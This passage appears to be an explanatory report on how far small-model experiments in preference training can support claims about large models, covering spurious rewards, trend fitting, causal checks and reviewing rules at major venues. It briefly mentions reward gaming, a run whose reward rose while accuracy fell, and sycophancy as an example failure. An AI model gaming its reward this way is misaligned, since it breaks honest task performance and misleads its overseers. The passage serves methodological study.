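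Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's limit on the size of an update, which can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons through a problem by writing Python code that it doesn't run. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with uninformative rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

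Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. The other is that stronger models gain from random rewards whatever their family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the effect depends on the prompt as well as the starting model. An OLMo 2 model trained on strings of random tokens reached very different accuracy depending on whether the strings came with instructions for solving mathematics problems.

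Part of the gain may also reflect a weak baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated the starting model's accuracy. Shao and colleagues reported a starting accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model in *A Sober Look*. Prabhu also co-wrote *A Sober Look*, so the two critiques aren't fully independent. With the higher baseline, the random-reward policy's score of 70.8% is a gain of 6.5 points instead of 21.4. This comparison is slightly unfair, because better test settings might raise the trained policy's score too. The difference between model families doesn't depend on this comparison, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced that difference with Qwen and Llama models.

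The invented team should therefore add a control in which it assigns the preference labels at random, so that they contain no preference to learn. If the model trained with its loss still beats the SFT model by several points, something other than preference learning must be responsible, such as a change in response length. The team should also repeat the main comparison in a second model family, for example with GPT-Neo at 125M and 1.3B. A larger model from the same family isn't a substitute, because it usually has similar pretraining data and may share the same quirk. A small model also can't rule the quirk out for large ones, because Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards.

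### Fitting a trend through three sizes

Suppose the team tunes both losses equally at three OPT sizes and finds gains of 6 points at 125M, 4 at 350M and 2.5 at 1.3B. With $N$ as the number of parameters, the best-fitting straight line in $\log_{10} N$ is

$$\text{gain} \approx 4.17 - 3.41\,(\log_{10} N - 8.58)$$

The gain falls by 3.4 points for every tenfold increase in size and reaches zero at about 6.4 billion parameters. This doesn't necessarily mean that the new loss is useless at production scale.

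Three data points can't support that conclusion. If each gain comes from eight unpaired runs per method and $\sigma$ is 2 points, its standard error is one point. The 95% interval for the size at which the line reaches zero then runs from 1.6 billion to about 500 trillion parameters. If the team has to estimate the error from the scatter of the data around the line, the interval for the slope is −10.0 to +3.2 points per tenfold increase in size, so the data don't rule out a gain that grows with size.

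The intervals also depend on the assumption that a straight line is the right curve. Another plausible curve multiplies the gain by 0.42 for every tenfold increase in size. It passes within 0.06 points of all three results, closer than the line does, and never reaches zero.

| Curve | Gain at 1.3B | Forecast at 6.7B | Forecast at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.4 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Constant ratio | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

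The team can test these forecasts by training OPT-6.7B with both losses and leaving the result out of the fit. It should write down the forecasts before the larger runs begin. Adding the 6.7B result to the fit would move the curve towards that result and leave no data to test it with.

One run per method is a weak test, since the difference between two runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. Eight runs per method lower the standard error to one point and take about 140 GPU-hours. Suppose the gain at 6.7B is then 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of −0.9 to 3.3. That interval would rule out a constant six-point gain but would be consistent with both curves. Distinguishing the curves would take about 32 runs per method, or 570 GPU-hours.

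Models in a ladder should also differ as little as possible except in size. The OPT family is convenient, but its 350M model applies its normalization layers in a different place from the others, so a surprising result at 350M might come from that rather than from size. Win rates against an SFT model of the same size can shift because the opponent improves with size, so the team should report the average gold reward alongside them.

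### Measuring what causes the gain

The team believes that its loss works by limiting the damage from wrong labels. It can measure that damage at each size by also training DPO on clean labels and comparing the two DPO policies' accuracy on unseen, correctly labelled pairs. Suppose the flipped labels lower DPO's accuracy by eight points at 125M and three at 1.3B. The new loss would then have less damage to limit in the larger model, which would explain why the gain shrinks.

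An experiment at 125M parameters can test this explanation. The team flips fewer labels, until DPO loses only three points of accuracy at this size too. If the explanation is right, the gain should fall from 6 points to around 2.5 without any change in model size, and with no added flips it should almost vanish. If five of the six points remained, the loss function would be helping in some other way, and the noise explanation would be a poor basis for predicting what happens at scale.

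Measuring the cause of an effect in a small model can make it much safer to forecast whether the effect will appear in a large one. Someone with a 70B model could train it with DPO on clean and flipped labels, measure how much the flips hurt performance, and judge whether the new loss is worth trying. For real data, where nobody knows which labels are wrong, the team could ask several careful annotators to relabel a sample of 200 pairs. If the true noise rate were 25%, this would estimate it to within about six percentage points.

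The team should choose its measurements to suit the method. For a variance-reduction method, it should record the ratio of noise scale to batch size. For any method with a separate reward model, it should record the reward model's accuracy on responses from the current policy and how much the rewards vary between responses. That variation can matter more than accuracy, according to work that Guo and colleagues cite.

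Some of these measurements need fewer runs than a final score does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied too much between three seeds to be usable, but all three policies reasoned entirely in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. Even a good intermediate measurement does not replace measuring the outcome. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

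The labeller or reward model also needs its own size comparison. Suppose the team had used a reward model of the same size as each policy to label its preference pairs. The gain would fall from 6 points to 2.5 between the smallest and largest setups, and the policy's size would look like the cause. Training all four combinations could give a different answer:

| Policy | Labels from a 125M reward model | Labels from a 1.3B reward model |
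|---|---|---|
| 125M | 6 points | 3 points |
| 1.3B | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |

In this example, better labels account for nearly all of the decline. The new loss would still help a large policy trained on poor labels, but it would help a small policy trained on good labels much less. The same design works for PPO if the labeller is replaced by the reward model that scores the responses.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

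The study can support claims of different strength, and each needs more evidence than the one before. The example sentences use the invented results.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | A sentence the team could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the effect can occur | One model size, with enough runs to rule out chance and a check that the model has the abilities involved | "Wrong labels can leave a DPO policy worse than the SFT model it started from, as they did in all eight of our OPT-125M runs." |
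| Direction: the effect has this sign | The same sign at three or more sizes and in a second model family, with a measured cause that should also be present in larger models | "More wrong labels lowered DPO's win rate at every size we tested, in both OPT and GPT-Neo, and we expect the same in larger models." |
| Ranking: method A beats method B | All of the above, with equal tuning at every size, enough runs to detect the smallest gain claimed, and a larger size held out as a test | "Our loss beat DPO on OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At 6.7 billion we could not tell them apart." |
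| Magnitude: the gain is this large | A measurement at the size in question, or a forecast with an interval narrow enough to be useful that has already passed a test at a larger size | "The gain at 1.3 billion parameters was 2.5 points, give or take 2. We have no reliable estimate for production models." |

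## What do reviewers ask of small-model evidence in alignment papers?

The invented team now has a paper to submit. Papers like this mostly go to general machine-learning and language-processing venues, where several anonymous researchers review each submission and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their reviews. The written instructions at these venues set no minimum model size. Reviewers are supposed to judge whether the evidence supports the claims, so whether it is fair to request a larger model depends largely on what the authors say they have shown. Much less is known about how reviewers apply the instructions.

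### When a request for more experiments is fair

ACL Rolling Review handles submissions to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its *ARR peer review guidelines* list common mistakes in reviews and common problems in papers, each with a code, and several apply directly to small-model studies.

Under H13 of the ACL Rolling Review guidelines, a missing experiment counts against a paper only if a claim in the paper depends on it, and the reviewer has to explain why. Any other request for experiments belongs among the suggestions, because a reviewer can always think of another one. H14 applies the same test to comparisons with closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. These comparisons may not mean much, because a closed model may have seen the test questions in training. ACL Rolling Review also suspects that many reviewers ask for them because they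 assume only the "best" models can answer scientific questions, an assumption it rejects.

Every submission needs a limitations section, and chairs can reject a paper without review if it has none. H16 therefore warns reviewers against copying the stated limitations into their list of weaknesses. A reviewer who thinks a stated limitation invalidates the work has to argue for that view. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviews with common faults to the area chair, who judges the complaint before writing a recommendation.

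Under M4, authors must also explain why they chose their models, in a way that fits the scope of their claims. R2 covers claims about a population that the tested sample doesn't represent, and one of its examples is "LLMs of a certain size != LLMs". Under G2, a team can't defend its choice of OPT-125M just by citing earlier papers that used it if the reviewer has good reason to think those papers were wrong to do so.

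H13 and R2 both depend on what the team claims, though they seem to conflict. If the team writes in its abstract that its loss makes the alignment of large language models robust to wrong labels, it is claiming something about models it hasn't tested, and a reviewer can fairly ask for a test on a larger one. If it claims only that the loss beat DPO on OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, a request for a 70B run is only a suggestion. The table applies the guidelines to comments the team might receive.

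| Comment in a review | When it counts as a weakness | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "Test the loss on a 7B model." | If the claim covers models of that size | H13, R2 |
| "Compare it with a closed model." | If the comparison bears directly on the claim | H14 |
| "Why only OPT?" | If the team gives no reason, or one that doesn't fit the claim | M4 |
| "DPO ran with default settings." | If better tuning could have changed the result | R1 |
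| "The main result has no error bars." | Usually, although the guidelines call significance tests an ideal | R5 |
| "Another language model is the only judge." | If the team didn't check the judge's reliability on this task | M1 |
| "The authors admit that they tested only small models." | If the reviewer can show that this invalidates the work | H16 |

R2 also applies to large models. A team that tests only a 70B model and makes a claim about language models in general is generalizing beyond its sample in the same way. In practice, reviewers probably worry less about this, because companies mostly deploy large models.

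### Claims and evidence at other venues

NeurIPS, one of the three largest general machine learning conferences along with ICML and ICLR, requires authors to state in its *Paper Checklist* (2026) whether the claims in their abstract and introduction reflect the paper's scope. The claims should match how far readers can expect the results to generalize. The 2022 checklist guidelines had the same wording.

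With this wording, the team can still say that it expects a gain at 7 billion parameters if it has measured what causes its gain and has good reason to think the cause is also present at that size. ACL Rolling Review requires authors to mark such a sentence as conjecture (R3). Both venues also let authors describe a larger goal as motivation if they make clear that they haven't reached it, so the team can open its paper with the problem of wrong labels in production models.

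ICML (2026) asks reviewers to rate soundness and significance separately, each on a four-point scale. A paper that makes a modest claim based on a careful experiment with a 125-million-parameter model could get the top mark for soundness and a low one for significance. Separate ratings are useful because "the model is too small" can mean either that the result doesn't support the claim or that it isn't important enough, and the two objections need different answers.

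ICLR (2026) tells reviewers that a paper doesn't need state-of-the-art results. Reviewers may ask for more experiments, but these should be limited in scope and validate results already in the paper. Another seed or a better-tuned baseline clearly qualifies, but a first run at 70 billion parameters doesn't fit well because it would usually test a new claim.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has the clearest rule for papers that claim too much. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, authors must address any gap between their claims and evidence, but they can do so by reducing the claims instead of running more experiments. The journal also asks whether some of its readers would be interested in the findings.

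### Allowances for limited compute

COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, is the most explicit about accepting risk. Its *Review Guidelines*, in the version on its development site, ask reviewers to remember that most researchers lack access to large-scale compute. The organizers concede that some small-scale results will fail at larger scale, but they say others will hold, and the field may lose those unless reviewers are willing to "make a bet on them".

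COLM's other criteria still apply to small studies. It values strong experimental design and metrics that measure what they are meant to measure, and it expects authors to be honest about limitations. Reviewers shouldn't reject a paper immediately for one weakness or accept it for one strength alone. Limited compute is a much better reason for not testing a 70B model than for reporting only a single run at 125 million parameters.

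In its main conference handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers who propose an experiment to say what question it would answer and to remember that authors may lack the computing resources to run it quickly. Area chairs list the issues that could change the decision, and NeurIPS tells them to leave out issues such as "unreasonable requests for additional experiments", but the handbook doesn't define "unreasonable". It also gives limited evaluation as an example of a weakness in both a borderline accept and a borderline reject, so two reviewers can agree about the weakness and still recommend opposite decisions.

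Authors also choose a contribution type when they submit, and under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines reviewers should judge each type differently. A theory paper needs no experiments, and any it includes can be used to study the theory without having to match the best applied models. A paper like Chowdhury and colleagues' on robust DPO could benefit from this rule if its main contribution were the proof, but a claim that the loss improves production models would still need its own support.

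Another type, Concept & Feasibility, is for highly original ideas that are too large to validate in one paper, though authors still have to support their claims strongly. Small-model research seems to suit this type, but most new variants of DPO probably wouldn't qualify.

The type for negative results is also demanding. Authors have to analyse why the experiment failed, and the result has to be surprising and change how researchers approach an important question. A null result for self-critique at 125 million parameters would be unlikely to meet this standard, since nobody would expect the method to work at that size.

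### What authors can do after the reviews arrive

Reviewers often ask for a larger model after the authors have finished their experiments, so the rules for responding matter as much as the rules for reviewing. At NeurIPS, authors can report new results in their replies but can't submit a revised paper during the discussion, and the decision is still based on the original submission. A successful run on a 7B model may help answer a reviewer's doubt, but it isn't supposed to make up for missing evidence for the original paper's main claim. At ICLR, authors can revise the paper during the discussion.

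ACL Rolling Review lets authors resubmit in a later cycle and request the same reviewers. Those reviewers should check whether the authors fixed the original problems, and generally shouldn't raise new ones. So in their first review, they need to state clearly which experiments they want and how much the results would affect their assessment. Otherwise a team could spend weeks training a 7B model for a reviewer who was never likely to accept the paper.

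The invented team needs much more than one run of each loss for a fair comparison. In the study designed earlier, it tried 24 combinations of settings per loss and then made eight final runs per loss, for a total of 64 runs across the two losses. The table gives the cost of repeating this comparison at four sizes, under the earlier assumptions about data, GPU speed and memory.

| Policy size | GPU-hours for 64 runs | Time on eight GPUs | Memory for one run |
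|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 11 | 1.3 hours | 2 gigabytes |
| 1.3 billion | 111 | 14 hours | 21 gigabytes |
| 6.7 billion | 572 | 3 days | 107 gigabytes |
| 70 billion | 5,973 | 31 days | 1.1 terabytes |

The times leave out evaluation and assume that all eight GPUs work efficiently, so real experiments would take longer, but the differences are still large enough to guide a reviewer. The team could finish the 1.3B comparison in under five days on a single GPU. The 6.7B comparison would take about 12 days on two GPUs, which is most of the two weeks that ICML 2026 allowed for author-reviewer discussion. The 70B comparison isn't a realistic request for most groups, and a single untuned 70B run would be weak evidence anyway.

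### What researchers say about requests from reviewers

Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 people in the ACL community for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. Of these, 30.1% said that in the previous three years a reviewer had asked them for experiments too expensive for their budget, and 52.6% said this hadn't happened.

Of those who judged the criticism, 65.9% considered it unjustified. The question defined a request as justified, much as H13 does, if the original, smaller experiments hadn't sufficiently supported the paper's main claims. But the respondents were judging criticism of their own papers, and their reviewers might have given a very different figure.

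The requests were also concentrated among relatively few people. Of the roughly 94 respondents who had received at least one, 77 (82%) had received more than one. If every researcher had been equally likely to receive such requests, only about 17% would have received a second. Differences in how many papers people submit could partly explain this. Researchers with very small budgets are also likely to find more requests too expensive. However, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between students, academics and industry researchers, or between junior and senior researchers, in whether they had received such a request.

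The survey found that access to compute was unequal. Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 85.6% of all the GPUs in the survey. In the previous year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that was important for one of their projects. About a third (34.3%) often or always felt that the community would have valued their work more if they had had more compute.

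These figures don't show how often reviewers demand larger models. An expensive request could also be for more seeds, a wider search for settings or a new pretraining run, and the survey didn't separate these kinds of request. It also didn't record whether the papers were accepted. People who worry about compute may also have been more likely to respond, and Lee and colleagues say that their sample, which included no responses from Africa, doesn't represent the whole community.

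The survey is also old. It took place in July 2021, before InstructGPT and DPO, so its respondents almost certainly weren't describing reviews of preference-training papers. Some reviewing rules have also changed since then. In the survey, 83.7% of respondents wanted reviewers to justify requests for extra experiments. ACL Rolling Review now requires this when a reviewer treats the missing experiment as a serious weakness, though reviewers may not always comply.

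### Two reviews of small experiments

ICLR publishes two reviews from past conferences as examples of good reviewing. Both are of papers about reinforcement learning on small simulated tasks rather than language models. The papers' evidence has the same weakness as small-model evidence, because the authors tested general methods in settings much simpler than many where people would want to use them.

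One reviewer recommended rejecting a paper about a new way to learn predictions of future reward. The authors had tested it on Mountain Car and Acrobot, two simple control problems, and on the video game Pong. The reviewer asked why there were so few runs on Mountain Car and pointed out that most of the results weren't statistically significant. The reviewer also called one experiment an invalid comparison because it used the same step size for every method, and that value might suit the new method better.

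DQN, the standard method in the comparison, did worse than the new method on the simple problems but better on Pong. The reviewer suspected that the authors had tuned DQN poorly for the simple problems, while its usual settings already suited Pong. The same doubt arises when a new loss beats DPO at 125 million parameters but loses to it at 7 billion. The reviewer also complained that no experiment showed that the problem the method was meant to solve existed. In an alignment paper, the equivalent would be testing a method for reducing sycophancy on a model that shows none.

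The other reviewer leaned towards accepting a paper about training a policy together with a network that estimates its future reward. The reviewer asked to see the effect of each improvement on several tasks instead of one, and asked how much extra computation the method took. The reviewer also had several questions about the theory and offered to raise the score if the authors clarified it.

The two reviewers asked for more runs, better baselines and a clearer demonstration of the problem, all of which would be feasible at 125 million parameters. Neither asked for a much larger experiment. But ICLR chose these reviews as models of good practice, so they are better evidence of what the conference wants than of what authors usually receive.

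A count of public reviews would also be biased, because NeurIPS publishes the reviews of every accepted paper but those of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Suppose that reviewers ask for a larger model in 30% of accepted small-model papers and 60% of rejected ones, that a quarter of the papers are accepted, and that a tenth of the rejected ones have public reviews. The request would then appear in 37% of the papers with public reviews, compared with 52.5% of all the papers. Reading only the public reviews would lead someone to underestimate how often reviewers ask for a larger model, and to miss many of the rejected papers, where the request mattered most.

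### Should reviewers demand larger models?

Requiring large-scale experiments would exclude researchers who can't run them. Lee and colleagues found unequal access to compute, so requiring a 70B experiment in papers about preference training would limit who could publish on the subject. COLM argues that leaving this research to a few laboratories would stifle innovation and understanding. The requirement could also weaken the evidence, because a team that spends its whole budget on one large run can't afford the repeated runs and controls that make a small result trustworthy.

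The argument for requiring experiments on larger models is that readers will use the results to make decisions about large models. If authors present their method as a way to align large language models, its performance on OPT-125M is only indirect evidence for that claim. Hong and colleagues found reversals with ORPO, and Bai and colleagues found them with RLHF, so reviewers have good reason to be cautious. The stakes may be higher for a safety method than for a faster optimizer, because a developer who relies on a defence that fails at scale may not notice the failure until the model causes harm.

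Part of the disagreement is about what publication means. A test at 125 million parameters may be enough if publication tells other researchers that an idea deserves a larger test, but it is plainly inadequate if publication certifies that a method is ready to use. COLM's bet assumes the first view, and it succeeds only if someone later runs the larger test and publishes the result even when the method fails. Few alignment teams do this, which weakens the case for accepting small results on trust.

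The two sides may also have different models in mind. Limited compute is a strong reason not to require a 70B model, but a weak one when the request is for a 1.3B model, which fits on a single data-centre GPU. Adding a second size also tests the claim more than the increase in parameters suggests, because it can reveal that the ranking of methods already changes at that size. Asking for OPT-1.3B is therefore a fairly modest request, though the experiments could take weeks for groups with only older or slower hardware.

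### How far a narrower claim helps

Suppose a team titles its paper "Noise-Robust Alignment for Large Language Models". A reviewer could reasonably reject it for lack of evidence, even if its small-model experiments were excellent. The same experiments may fully support the title "Limiting the Damage from Randomly Flipped Preference Labels in Small Language Models", which also makes readers much less likely to infer something the team hasn't shown.

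The narrower claim has to appear in the abstract, where people will read it. A team that keeps the broad claim there still overclaims, even if its limitations section admits that it tested only small models. H16 protects authors who are honest about limitations, and reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML should reward that honesty too, but R2 still applies to the abstract. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both want important limitations stated alongside the contributions in the abstract and introduction.

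Authors can answer a complaint of overclaiming by narrowing the claim, but the narrower claim doesn't help a developer decide whether to use the method at 70 billion parameters. It can also make the paper less interesting. "Our loss beats DPO on OPT-125M" is easy to support, but few people need to align OPT-125M for its own sake. A paper with such a claim may meet TMLR's evidence criterion and still have trouble meeting its requirement that the work interest readers.

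Other narrow claims lose much less value without large-model experiments. Re and colleagues refuted a published theorem with a two-letter counterexample, and a larger model would have added nothing to the refutation. A small experiment that identifies why a loss function works also keeps much of its value. Reviewers' requests for larger models are most reasonable when a paper's main contribution is a ranking of methods, since readers mostly want a ranking to choose a method for a larger model.

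A reviewer of the invented team's paper could ask the team either to compare the two losses at 1.3 billion parameters, with equal tuning and several runs of each, or to remove the claim about large language models from the title and abstract. ICML asks reviewers to explain how possible answers would change their evaluation, so the reviewer should also say whether the narrower version would be enough for acceptance. If it wouldn't, the reviewer objects to the paper's significance, and the team should know that before it uses 111 GPU-hours on the larger model.
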